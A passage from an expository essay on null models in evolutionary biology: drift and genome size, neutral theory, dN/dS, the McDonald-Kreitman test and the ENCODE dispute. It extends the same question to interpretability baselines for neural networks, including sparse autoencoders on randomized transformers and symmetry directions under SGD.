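Lynch (2011), in *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution*, replied that the correction made no sense for this variable. He and Conery had estimated N_eu from silent-site diversity, the genetic differences among individuals alive today. Such differences within a species typically go back about 4N_e generations, to a time long after mice and humans split, so none of their common ancestor's diversity remains. Whitney, Boussau and colleagues (2011), in *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, answered that relatives can lose their ancestor's diversity and still end up with similar amounts, because they share the body size and mating habits that affect N_e. In the data, related species did have similar values of N_eu. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, also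 support this point. They estimated N_e for 120 species and found a strong resemblance between relatives across the whole tree, though none within the mammals.

Lynch also objected that Whitney and Garland's tree gave every branch the same length, although some branches represent far more generations than others. Whitney and colleagues pointed out that using an uncorrected regression also means assuming a tree, one in which humans are as closely related to bacteria as to mice. They then reran the standard correction with two versions of the tree and three sets of branch lengths, and found no significant relationship in any of the six runs.

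However, their results are more mixed than this suggests. When they took branch lengths from fossils or ribosomal RNA, the standard correction fitted the data much worse than no correction. With these branch lengths, a more flexible model, which estimates from the data how much ancestry matters, estimated no effect of ancestry and recovered the original strong relationship, with an r² of 0.61 to 0.64. Whitney and colleagues preferred equal branch lengths because they fitted best, and the flexible model with equal lengths makes the data about 19 times as likely as the uncorrected regression does. This is reasonable evidence for the correction, but it comes from 29 species and from branch lengths that they call arbitrary.

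Another objection was that the theory predicts a threshold, not a straight line. Two species on the same side of the threshold should then have similar genomes even if their N_eu differs, so comparing them would reveal nothing. Whitney and colleagues replied that Lynch and Conery had themselves fitted a straight line to genome size. They conceded that a threshold model would have been better for introns and mobile elements, but only two of the 15 species with intron counts, and three of the 18 with mobile-element data, had a high enough N_eu to be above the threshold. Those are too few to test for a threshold by any method.

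Bacteria posed a more serious problem. Kuo and colleagues had compared 42 paired bacterial genomes and found that the bacteria under stronger drift had smaller genomes. Whitney and Garland took this as evidence against the theory, but Lynch took it as support. He argued that when selection is weak, mutation determines whether a genome grows or shrinks, and that bacteria lose DNA by mutation more often than they gain it, whereas mobile elements tend to enlarge eukaryotic genomes. Whitney and colleagues considered this a revision of the theory, because Lynch and Conery had predicted that stronger drift would go with larger genomes across all of life. They added that nearly any correlation would fit the theory if its defenders could choose the direction of mutation afterwards. The complaint is fair, but biologists can answer it by measuring insertions and deletions in laboratory lines before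 they look at genome size. In 2011 there were too few such measurements to settle the matter.

The two sides disagreed more about how much the theory explains than about the theory itself. Lynch admitted that it is hard to test by comparing species. Whitney and colleagues accepted that smaller populations should fix more slightly harmful mutations, but they thought 66 percent was far too high and asked whether the true share might be 6 percent, or even 0.6 percent.

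### Comparisons between close relatives

One way around the problem is to compare genomes across many separate cases in which N_e changed. Lefébure, Morvan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Less effective selection leads to larger genomes*, using asellid isopods, small crustaceans related to woodlice. Their 22 species represent 11 independent moves from surface water to groundwater, where food is scarce. They estimated how well selection was working from dN/dS, the rate at which protein-changing mutations become fixed divided by the rate for silent ones. This ratio rises when drift is strong because more slightly harmful protein changes become fixed. It was higher in the groundwater species, and Lefébure and colleagues ruled out positive selection and genes that had stopped working as explanations. Bénitière and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the species with low N_e have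 larger genomes than their sister species.

This pattern recurs across separate moves underground, which a single ancient coincidence cannot explain, so it is the strongest comparative evidence for Lynch's account. According to a summary by the French biology laboratory LBBE, a 2025 study by Mérel and colleagues found a similar result in 76 species of *Drosophila* fruit flies, with more mobile elements where selection was less effective.

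In birds, the cause of a change in N_e is unusually clear. Female birds have one Z and one W chromosome, and they pass the W to their daughters along with their mitochondria. Where the W no longer exchanges DNA with the Z, the W and the mitochondrial genome are inherited as one block. Selection against a harmful mutation on the W then also removes the mitochondria inherited with it, which lowers the N_e of the mitochondrial genome. In *ZW Sex Chromosome Differentiation in Palaeognathous Birds*, Weinstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 15 species from the group that includes ostriches and kiwis. Across these species, 30 to 99 percent of the chromosome pair has stopped exchanging DNA.

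As expected, selection on the mitochondria was weaker where that share was larger, with mitochondrial dN/dS about 1.5 times as high in the species with the largest non-exchanging regions as in those with the smallest. But the mitochondrial genomes were no larger (P = 0.93), and neither was the DNA between their genes (P = 0.83). One objection is that these genomes hardly vary in size, ranging from 15.8 to 18.9 thousand base pairs. Weinstein and colleagues reply that the lack of variation is itself a failure of the theory, since N_e did vary. That reply is only partly convincing, because a 1.5-fold rise in dN/dS may reflect too small a change in N_e for much extra DNA to accumulate, particularly in animal mitochondria, whose high mutation rates make extra DNA more hazardous.

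Other narrow comparisons have found no support for the theory. *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* (Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy, 2021) found no correlation between census population size and genome size in 199 mammals. But census size is a poor proxy for N_e. In Lewin and Eyre-Walker's data, a tenfold larger population goes with an N_e only 1.23 times as large. Salamanders are harder to reconcile with the theory. Some have enormous genomes, yet *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders* reports that selection is about as efficient in the species with larger genomes as in those with smaller ones.

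### Comparisons across many animals

Lynch and Conery had 30 species because few genomes were available in 2003. Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, had 807 species of birds, insects, mammals, ray-finned fishes and molluscs. They used dN/dS to estimate long-term N_e and checked this estimate against body mass and lifespan. As expected, larger and longer-lived animals, which tend to have smaller populations, had a higher dN/dS.

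Mobile elements explained much of the variation in genome size, with an r² of 0.75 before correction for ancestry and 0.42 after. Lynch's theory depends on this relationship, but it also depends on drift explaining the mobile elements. Before correction, dN/dS explained 28 percent of the variation in genome size and 9 percent of the variation in mobile-element content. After correction, both figures fell below 1 percent and neither relationship was significant. A second way of estimating dN/dS gave a very weak relationship with genome size, in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

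Mammals tend to have small populations and large genomes, and insects the reverse, so an uncorrected comparison that includes both shows the correlation Lynch predicted. Within individual animal groups, the pattern is inconsistent. Fishes with weaker selection had somewhat more mobile elements, but mammals with weaker selection had fewer.

Marino and colleagues left out the mutation rate, which is part of the theory, and treated extra DNA as equally hazardous in every lineage. They argue that their result is still a problem for any theory in which extra DNA is slightly harmful, whatever the reason, because all such theories predict that extra DNA builds up where N_e is small.

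Lewin and Eyre-Walker estimated N_e more directly. They divided each species' genetic diversity by a mutation rate that other researchers had measured by sequencing parents and offspring or laboratory lines. Their estimates run from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88.3 million for the single-celled *Paramecium tetraurelia*. Among the 63 animals and plants for which they had genome sizes, N_e explained 53 percent of the variation in genome size before correction and 2 percent after it (P = 0.28).

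They suggest that the timescale may be wrong. An estimate from present-day diversity covers roughly the last 4N_e generations, which is about 240,000 generations for a typical mammal in their data. Genomes may take many millions of years to grow. Lefébure and colleagues had similarly warned that recent population changes can hide the link when diversity is the only measure. This could explain Lewin and Eyre-Walker's result, but it does not so easily explain Marino and colleagues' result, because dN/dS reflects the whole period since a species split from its nearest relative in the tree.

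### Digital organisms

A simulation can vary population size while holding everything else constant, which comparisons between species cannot do. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete. Each program's genome is its list of instructions. LaBar and Adami started every population with the same 15-instruction ancestor and varied the population size from 10 to 10,000. They ran 100 populations of each size for 250,000 generations. Programs gained fitness by acquiring traits, each of which was the ability to carry out a particular logical operation on binary numbers.

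The smallest and largest populations evolved the longest genomes, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions, and populations of about 50 evolved the shortest. In populations below 100, a large fraction of the insertions that became fixed were slightly harmful, as Lynch's theory predicts. The largest populations usually fixed only beneficial insertions, which are rare but arise more often in a large population because it produces more mutations. The final median number of traits was four in populations of 10, zero in sizes between 10 and 1,000, and one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000.

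Part of the small populations' advantage came from their longer genomes, which mutated more often because Avida sets the mutation rate per instruction. When LaBar and Adami held the rate per genome constant, populations of 10 evolved two traits instead of four, still more than populations of any other size.

The experiment shows that drift can supply raw material that selection then turns into something useful, but only under narrow conditions. In the main experiment, 47 of the 100 smallest populations went extinct because their growing genomes accumulated harmful mutations, and the medians describe only the survivors. The result also depended on insertions being as common as deletions. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common, the small populations lost their advantage entirely and only the largest populations typically evolved any traits. This supports Lynch's answer about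 bacteria, that drift's effect on genome size depends on whether mutation tends to add or remove DNA. But the programs reproduce asexually and have no mobile elements, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much of an animal's genome arose this way.

### What drift does explain

The population genetics behind Lynch's argument has held up well. Lewin and Eyre-Walker compared protein-changing diversity with silent diversity within species and found that selection removes harmful variants less effectively where N_e is small. The relationship was clear only once they allowed for the difference between sexual and asexual species, and the two factors together explained only 26 percent of the variation. Weinstein and colleagues found the same weakening within the birds' mitochondria. The idea that drift affects mutation rates is also well supported. Marino and colleagues contrast their own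 result with large comparisons in which species with larger N_e copy DNA and splice RNA more accurately.

Genome size may behave differently because mobile elements don't supply slightly harmful mutations at a steady rate. Marino and colleagues point out that the elements spread in bursts, that lineages differ in how well they silence them, and that some lineages delete old copies much faster than others. Drift could therefore let mobile elements build up for a while, as in the isopods and fruit flies, and these other differences could hide the effect over longer periods. Nobody has yet shown that this happens. The share of the variation in genome size that drift explains across animals is still unknown and probably far below 66 percent. A claim that a particular species has a large genome because its population was small needs evidence from that species and its close relatives.

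## How is selection detected against a neutral background?

Genome size is hard to test for selection because nobody knows how large a genome would be without selection on its size. Hjelmen and Johnston (2017) point out in *The mode and tempo of genome size evolution in the subgenus Sophophora* that no particular sequence encodes genome size. Individual genes are easier to test. Some changes to a gene alter the protein it encodes and others do not, and both kinds accumulate in the same stretch of DNA over the same period. The changes that do not alter the protein can therefore serve as a control.

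### Neutral theory

In 1962 Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling found that the longer ago two species had split, the more amino acids differed between their haemoglobins. A few years later Jack Hubby and Richard Lewontin found far more protein variation within a species than most models had predicted. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that selection could not have caused all this change. For selection to replace one variant with another, carriers of the old variant have to leave fewer offspring, and he argued that at the observed rate of replacement a species would lose more offspring than it could sustain. He proposed that most of the replacements had no effect on fitness and spread by drift. Jack King and Thomas Jukes reached a similar conclusion a year later from biochemistry. According to the review *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), they noted that amino-acid changes tend to occur away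 from the working parts of an enzyme and usually swap one amino acid for a chemically similar one.

Kimura's theory also explains why haemoglobin changes so steadily. Suppose neutral mutations arise at a rate u per site per generation. Among the 2N copies of the site, 2Nu new neutral mutations appear in each generation, and each has the usual 1/(2N) chance of fixation. The rate at which neutral changes become fixed is therefore

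$$2Nu \times \frac{1}{2N} = u$$

Population size cancels out. A large population produces more neutral mutations, but each one has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over.

*The Neutral Theory of Molecular Evolution*, a 1979 article in Scientific American, attributes most evolutionary change at the molecular level, and most variation within a species, to the drift of equally fit variants. The theory does not claim that most mutations are harmless. Kimura accepted that many are harmful, but selection removes those early, so they hardly appear among the differences between species. If a fraction f of the mutations in a protein are neutral and the rest are badly harmful, the protein changes at a rate of fu, where u is its mutation rate.

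Tomoko Ohta's nearly neutral theory, which Ohta (2015) dates to 1973, made the division between neutral and harmful mutations less strict. Under this theory, many mutations are slightly harmful, and their fate depends on the effective population size, as in Lynch's account of introns. Lynch's argument about genomes largely extends Ohta's idea from single DNA letters to whole stretches of DNA.

Both theories are useful even to biologists who doubt them, because they serve as null models, which describe what we would see if selection had played no part. Neutral theory makes a numerical prediction, and a gene's departure from that prediction is evidence of selection.

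### dN/dS

A gene encodes a protein's amino acids in groups of three DNA letters. There are 64 such groups and only 20 amino acids, so several groups can stand for the same one. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all stand for glycine, so a mutation in the third letter is silent. A mutation that changes the first G to a C produces a different amino acid. In a typical gene, roughly three in four possible single-letter changes alter the protein.

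The ratio dN/dS compares how often the two types of change have become fixed since two species split. Suppose a gene has 300 amino-acid-changing sites and 100 silent sites, and that the two species differ at 6 of the former and 10 of the latter. Then

$$d_N = \frac{6}{300} = 0.02, \qquad d_S = \frac{10}{100} = 0.10, \qquad \frac{d_N}{d_S} = 0.2$$

If amino-acid changes were as harmless as silent ones, about 30 of the 300 sites would differ. Only six do, so something has removed the other 24, probably purifying selection. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the 16 differences had fallen at random over all 400 sites, ten or more would be at silent sites in only about one in 600 such genes.

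Neutral theory predicts a ratio near 1 for a gene whose protein no longer matters. A ratio clearly above 1 means that amino-acid changes became fixed faster than neutral ones. Drift alone cannot cause this, so positive selection must have favoured some of those changes. Real genes usually have ratios well below 1.

The dN/dS ratio does not show how harmful the missing changes were. On Kimura's account, a ratio of 0.2 means that 80 percent of amino-acid changes are badly harmful and 20 percent are neutral. On an extreme version of Ohta's account, every amino-acid change could be mildly harmful to the same degree. The formula for harmful mutations, S/(e^S − 1) with S = 4N_e|s|, gives 0.2 when S is about 2.7. For a related species whose effective population size is ten times smaller, Kimura's account predicts the same ratio of 0.2, while the extreme version of Ohta's predicts 0.87, because S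 falls to 0.27 and drift fixes most of the mildly harmful changes. Real genes have a mixture of effects, which is why the studies of isopods and of 807 animal species could use dN/dS to gauge drift.

### The McDonald-Kreitman test

If selection blocks 95 percent of amino-acid changes and strongly favours a few others, dN/dS may still be well below 1, which hides the adaptation. McDonald and Kreitman (1991), in *Adaptive Protein Evolution at the Adh Locus in Drosophila*, found a way to look for the favoured changes by also comparing the differences between species with the variation within a species.

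The McDonald–Kreitman test relies on the fact that strongly beneficial mutations spread much faster than neutral ones. A neutral mutation that eventually takes over needs about 4N_e generations on average, or four million if the effective population size, N_e, is a million. One with a 1 percent advantage needs about 3,000. A sample taken from a species at a given moment will therefore include many neutral mutations that are still spreading and hardly any strongly beneficial ones. After the beneficial ones have spread, however, they count as differences between species. So if all the changes are neutral, the ratio of amino-acid changes to silent changes should be the same within species as between them. If selection has caused some amino-acid changes to spread, the ratio should be higher between species.

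McDonald and Kreitman sequenced the gene for alcohol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in several individuals of three fruit-fly species. *Detecting positive selection in the genome* (Booker, Jackson and Keightley, 2017) gives the counts.

| | Fixed differences between species | Variable sites within species |
|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid changes | 7 | 2 |
| Silent changes | 17 | 42 |

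Within species there was one amino-acid change for every 21 silent ones, compared with seven for every 17 between species. The original analysis gave a P value of 0.006. *Fisher's exact test of independence*, a page from McDonald's later statistics handbook, uses a test better suited to small numbers and reports 0.0067. The page lists 43 silent variable sites where Booker and colleagues list 42, which makes no practical difference.

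The same four numbers yield an estimate of α, the fraction of fixed amino-acid changes that positive selection drove:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_s P_n}{D_n P_s} = 1 - \frac{17 \times 2}{7 \times 42} \approx 0.88$$

D is the number of fixed differences, P is the number of variable sites, and the subscripts n and s stand for amino-acid-changing and silent. If the within-species ratio applied to the fixed differences, we would expect only 0.8 amino-acid changes alongside the 17 silent ones. There were seven, so about six of them look adaptive. The estimate of 0.88 is very rough because the sample has only two variable amino-acid sites.

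dN/dS would not have revealed adaptation in these data. If the gene has the usual three amino-acid-changing sites for each silent one, its ratio is about 0.14, which correctly indicates strong purifying selection. Selection removes most amino-acid mutations in this enzyme, but it apparently favoured most of the few that became fixed.

Smith and Eyre-Walker, in *Adaptive protein evolution in Drosophila*, then applied the method to many genes and estimated that selection had fixed 45 percent of the amino-acid differences between two fruit-fly species. Estimates for humans are much lower, and some are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Booker and colleagues report that Nicolas Galtier estimated an average above 50 percent across 44 pairs of animal species, with primates among the exceptions. Taken at face value, Galtier's average contradicts Kimura's claim that drift fixes most amino-acid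 changes. The null model is still useful, because Galtier's estimate depends on it.

Galtier's results also show that a higher α does not necessarily mean faster adaptation. α was higher in species with larger N_e, but the rate of adaptive change relative to silent change had no significant relationship with N_e. α was higher because drift had fixed fewer slightly harmful changes in the larger populations, so adaptive changes made up a larger share of the total.

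### What defeats these tests

Silent sites are not always neutral. Several codons can code for the same amino acid, and cells translate some of them more efficiently than others. Weak selection for the efficient codons is most common in species with large N_e. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* explains that this selection reduces silent differences between species more than silent variation within them, which raises α. For example, a gene with 10 fixed amino-acid changes, 40 fixed silent changes, 5 variable amino-acid sites and 20 variable silent sites has an α of zero. If weak selection had removed a quarter of the fixed silent changes and a tenth of the variable ones, leaving 30 and 18, α would be 0.17 without any adaptive change. dN/dS would also rise by a third.

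Silent and amino-acid-changing sites must also mutate at the same rate. Comparing sites within one gene mostly ensures this, and *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* describes the McDonald-Kreitman test as robust to variation in the mutation rate. Differences in mutation rate are a bigger problem for comparisons between genes. If important genes mutated less often, as biologists have repeatedly proposed since 1972, they would change slowly between species even without purifying selection. According to the University of Bath's *No need to rewrite Darwin's theory of evolution, study finds* (2026), Sofia Radrizzani and Laurence Hurst looked for this lower mutation rate in the largest collection yet of spontaneous mutations in *E. coli* and baker's yeast and found no evidence of it.

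Population size is harder to control for, because the two halves of the McDonald-Kreitman table cover different periods. Variation within a species reflects its recent past, while fixed differences have accumulated since the species split. In a comparison of the house mouse and the brown rat described by Booker and colleagues, α, the estimated fraction of changes that were adaptive, is 0.32 with variation from mice and −0.29 with variation from rats, although both calculations use the same differences between the species. Rats probably went through a recent population bottleneck, which let slightly harmful amino-acid variants become more common. A negative fraction is impossible, so the rat estimate is clearly wrong, but an overestimate can go unnoticed. If a species fixed many slightly harmful changes during a long period at small size and then grew, its present variation would contain few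 harmful variants, and the fixed changes would look adaptive.

Chen (2021) considers this type of error widespread. In a survey of primates, birds, fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis*, the strength of purifying selection rarely stayed constant for long, and changes in it often produced false signals of positive selection in the tests. Chen concluded that the large literature on positive selection between species needs to be reassessed. That conclusion is sweeping, but the mouse and rat figures show that the error does occur.

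Averaging over a gene hides adaptation in the other direction. Suppose that 20 of a gene's 300 amino-acid-changing sites touch a virus and evolve at three times the neutral rate, while the other 280 evolve at a tenth of it. The ratio for the whole gene is

$$\frac{20 \times 3 + 280 \times 0.1}{300} \approx 0.29$$

which looks like ordinary purifying selection. Testing small groups of sites separately avoids the averaging but leaves fewer changes to count. Pooling many genes gives larger counts, but it can introduce a bias of its own if the genes that change fastest also have the least neutral variation.

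Researchers can also look for selection in the neutral DNA around a gene. Genetic draft, the loss of variation near a spreading beneficial mutation, should be strongest where chromosomes rarely exchange pieces. In fruit flies, such regions do have less variation. But background selection, in which harmful mutations are removed along with the neutral variants near them, should produce almost the same pattern. Some geneticists now use background selection instead of pure drift as the null model for how variation differs along the genome.

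Traits with no silent sites, such as genome size, need a different null model. Hjelmen and Johnston compared the genome sizes of 87 fruit-fly species with those expected from a random walk along their family tree. They used a statistic that equals 0 when relatives are no more alike than species picked at random, and 1 when they are as alike as a random walk predicts. Its value was 0.987. Climate seemed to predict genome size (P = 0.015) until they accounted for ancestry (P = 0.60). Both results fit gradual change without adaptation to climate. They fit less well with adaptation to each species' own habitat, although selection could also make relatives that share a habitat alike.

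### Adaptation that looks neutral

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* that a process far from neutral can produce neutral patterns. They started from experiments in which biologists make thousands of mutants of a gene in yeast or *E. coli* and measure how fast each one grows. More than 1 percent of the mutations were beneficial.

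Neutral theory requires that far fewer than 1 percent of mutations be beneficial. Suppose the advantage is 0.1 percent and N_e is a million. Then S is 4,000, and each beneficial mutation is about 4,000 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. If 1 percent of mutations were beneficial, they alone would become fixed at 40 times the rate expected if all mutations were neutral, so dN/dS would be at least 40, which is higher than in any ordinary gene.

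Zhang's group proposes that environments change before these mutations can take over. A mutation that helps in one environment may do harm in the next, which geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy. The study's supplement distinguishes this from an older model in which the good and bad effects roughly cancel over time. In the new model, the average effect over many generations is negative, so the mutation becomes more common for a while and then declines. The silent and amino-acid differences that remain in the long run are mostly neutral, although the process that produced them was not, as Zhang said in the university's announcement, *A new theory of molecular evolution* (2025).

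The group tested the idea on yeast. Some populations spent 800 generations in one growth medium, while others spent 80 generations in each of ten media. A mutation with a 5 percent advantage multiplies about 55-fold in 80 generations, far too little for a single copy to take over a population of a million, but 800 generations is ample time. As the model predicts, far fewer beneficial mutations became fixed in the changing environments.

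In their published reports, the reviewers of the submitted draft were interested but not fully persuaded. One objected that the 21 genes in the main dataset left out essential genes, in which many mutations would be lethal, and that most of the measured benefits were so small that a stricter cut-off might have reclassified them as neutral. Another noted that laboratory media are very artificial environments. The yeast experiment shows that changing conditions slow the spread of beneficial mutations, which few biologists would dispute, but it does not show how often this happens in nature. All the data also come from single-celled organisms. Even if the 1 percent figure is too high, a dN/dS below 1 and an unremarkable McDonald-Kreitman table do not show that selection was inactive, because they are also compatible with continuous selection that kept reversing direction.

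### The ENCODE dispute

Biologists can also study what a piece of DNA does today instead of how it has changed. The ENCODE project set out to map all the biochemical activity on the human genome, such as where cells copy DNA into RNA and where proteins attach to the DNA. In 2012 its researchers announced that 80.4 percent of the genome consisted of "functional elements". Many newspapers and some scientists took this to mean that junk DNA did not exist.

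Critics replied that the project had mistaken activity for function. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* argues that activity is expected even from DNA without a function, because molecular processes in cells are imprecise. Proteins that are supposed to recognise one RNA sequence will bind almost any RNA when tested alone. Sequencing detects RNA from nearly the whole genome, but much of it is present at less than one copy per thousand cells. Neutral theory suggests identifying function by whether selection has slowed the rate of change, and by that measure the review puts the functional share of the genome below 10 percent.

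Brunet and colleagues show that the two sides were using different concepts of function. The broadest counts any DNA that has an effect in the cell. A stricter one also requires that purifying selection maintain the effect. The strictest also requires that positive selection for that effect produced the DNA. ENCODE's 80 percent figure uses the broadest concept, and even then the project had to exclude some activity, because the cell copies all of its DNA when it divides and counting replication would have made the whole genome functional. A catalogue of activity can still be useful in medical research, but it does not show that selection produced or maintains 80 percent of the genome.

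The project lacked a null model. An activity count means little without knowing how much activity a useless stretch of DNA would show.

### Candidates for a null model in networks

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a similar problem. They can find neurons that respond to recognisable things and directions that stand for concepts, but they need to know how much of this structure would appear without learning. Geneticists have an unusually good control in silent sites, which they can identify from the genetic code before looking at the data. Silent sites lie among the sites of interest, mutate at about the same rate, and share the same population history. Nothing in a network obviously has all of these properties.

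For neural networks, the simplest substitute for a neutral background is an untrained network. Its weights are random, so any structure in its activity must come from the architecture or the input data. But because it has not been trained, it cannot be used to separate what a trained network learned from what the optimizer would have done to any network. Researchers can use narrower controls for narrower questions, such as comparing the coordinates of a representation with randomly rotated ones to see whether individual coordinates are special.

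Training on random labels comes closer to a neutral background. A researcher shuffles the labels in a set of pictures, so that a photograph of a dog may be labelled "teapot", and then trains as usual. Shuffling removes the relationship between picture and label but leaves the architecture, optimizer and pictures unchanged, so any structure that still forms does not depend on that relationship. However, a large enough network can lower the loss by memorising the shuffled labels, so training still applies selection pressure. This pressure to memorise may create structures that ordinary training would not.

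Runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the data order, are the closest match to Buri's replicate fly populations. If a structure appears in one run but not in another with the same loss, the task did not require it. Finding a structure in every run is weaker evidence that the task does require it. In evolution experiments, biologists often treat repeated changes to the same gene as a sign of selection. Song, Zhang and colleagues counted a gene in their yeast only if it had changed in at least two of 12 replicate populations, and a reviewer objected that with about 10,000 mutations, many genes would be hit twice by chance. In networks, an optimizer can also push every run in the same direction for reasons unrelated to the task. In the earlier two-weight example, every Adam run that starts from zero ends with equal weights, though the task does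 not require them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used random networks to test a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild a transformer's residual-stream vector by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope each direction, called a latent, will match one understandable concept. The main experiments used 64 latents for each number in the vector, so a vector of 4,096 numbers would have 262,144 latents, and only 32 could be active at a time.

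Autoencoders have far too many latents for people to examine, so a language model usually does it. The model reads passages in which a latent was active and writes a description of the latent. It then receives new passages with certain words marked and decides, from the description alone, whether the marked words activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Researchers often treat a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found real features of the network.

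Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights in the versions they used. They compared the following versions of each model:

| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | Replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix |
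| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | As above, but kept the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Step 0 | Used the model's actual weights before training began |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise at every occurrence |

They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens of text and scored 100 latents from each one. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Measures of reconstruction accuracy were also much closer between the trained and randomized models than between either and the control. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher, as an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found, so trained and randomized models seem to become harder to tell apart by these scores as they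 grow.

The control shows that the scores depend on each word having a consistent input vector. In a random network, the word "Paris" still enters as the same vector every time, and random layers pass some trace of it on. A latent that responds to that trace can easily and accurately be described as "the word Paris". In the control, "Paris" has a different random vector at each occurrence, so there is nothing consistent to describe. Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the scores. If an input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by a random matrix yields a sum of a few new directions, so the structure that the autoencoder is trained to find survives. In toy experiments, random layers even seemed to make inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters most.

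Heap and colleagues did separate the models with one measurement, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not grow, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few.

Heap and colleagues advise researchers to treat the usual scores as useful but insufficient, run randomized baselines routinely, and develop direct measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Their evidence covers only one family of models and one text dataset. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Still, Heap and colleagues' results show that a high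 average score is poor evidence of learning, much as ENCODE's 80.4 percent was poor evidence of function.

The choice of null model affected the result. The re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing kept the overall size of the trained weights, which results from training. A null model that retains an effect of training will make learning look less important than it was.

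### Why networks have no equivalent of dN/dS

A randomized baseline shows what a whole network would look like without training. The ratio dN/dS is more precise, comparing changes within one evolved gene to estimate how much selection affected them. An equivalent for networks would require a class of weight changes known in advance to be neutral and exposed to the same noise as the other weights.

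Some weight changes do satisfy the first two conditions. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so that on an input of 1 with target y the loss is (w₁w₂ − y)². Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes nothing about the network's behaviour. Moving a small distance along the direction (w₁, −w₂) leaves the product w₁w₂ the same, so this is a symmetry direction, one along which the weights change and the function does not. But the gradient is

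$$2(w_1 w_2 - y)\,(w_2,\; w_1)$$

and its component along the symmetry direction is proportional to w₂w₁ − w₁w₂, which is zero. This is true whatever y is, so it is true for every minibatch. Minibatch noise comes from differences between gradients, and none of those gradients has any component in this direction. Apart from small errors due to the finite step size, plain SGD never moves the weights along it.

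In DNA, a copying error is equally likely whether or not it will affect the protein, so silent sites mutate freely and serve as a molecular clock. In a neural network, by contrast, the noise and the signal come from the same gradient, so a direction that doesn't affect the loss receives neither. Adam and weight decay can move weights along symmetry directions, but this movement reflects how the optimizer works and is a poor measure of how fast noise moves the other weights.

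Weights that barely affect the loss could also serve as a reference class, but a researcher can find them only by measuring the trained network. A weight that hardly matters at one point in training may also matter later, when the weights around it have changed. Silent sites can become important too, but researchers can use the genetic code to list sites that are likely to be neutral before they measure anything.

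The McDonald-Kreitman test also requires variation within a population, which a single network does not have. A researcher could make several copies partway through a run, train them separately, and compare how they differ from each other with how far they have all moved from an earlier checkpoint. That would supply the variation and divergence the test compares, but not an equivalent of silent mutations, which the test uses as its neutral baseline.

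One could create a neutral class by adding random noise of the same size to every weight at each step, as Grimmer does to represent drift. Movement along symmetry directions would then have a known source, and slower movement in other directions would suggest that the loss was constraining the weights. But the added noise might also change which structures form, so the result might not apply to an ordinary run. Tests that compare each weight's path with a random walk need no neutral class, but they have to assume a model of the noise.

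## Do network weights drift as genomes do?

Plain SGD keeps a network's position along a symmetry direction fixed, except for small errors from its finite step size. These errors accumulate over a long run, and in a network with two weights they move the weights to one particular solution regardless of the minibatch noise. In genetic drift, by contrast, chance determines whether a neutral allele is lost or fixed.

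### Symmetry directions in common networks

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Every ReLU neuron has this rescaling symmetry.

Weights that feed into a normalization step have a scale symmetry. Multiplying them all by ten does not change the normalized output, because the normalization divides the ten out. Softmax has a translation symmetry, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the attention weights.

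Rotation symmetries occur where one weight matrix directly follows another, because the first can rotate a vector and the second can rotate it back. Attention heads in transformers have a similar symmetry. Each head scores a token by comparing two vectors, a query and a key, and applying the same rotation to both leaves the score unchanged.

Swapping two neurons along with their connections is also a symmetry, but a discrete one, so it gives the weights no direction to move in. The other symmetries are continuous, and they all work like the pair of multiplied weights. Moving along the symmetry direction doesn't change the loss on any training example, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved this for translation, scale and rescaling symmetries in *Neural Mechanics*, and showed that minibatch noise has no component there either.

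### Two weights worked in full

Take a network whose output is u·w·x, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uw. By the chain rule, the slope for u is gw and the slope for w is gu. One SGD step with learning rate η gives

$$u' = u - \eta g w, \qquad w' = w - \eta g u$$

Squaring both and subtracting, the two terms in 2ηguw cancel, which leaves

$$u'^2 - w'^2 = (u^2 - w^2)(1 - \eta^2 g^2)$$

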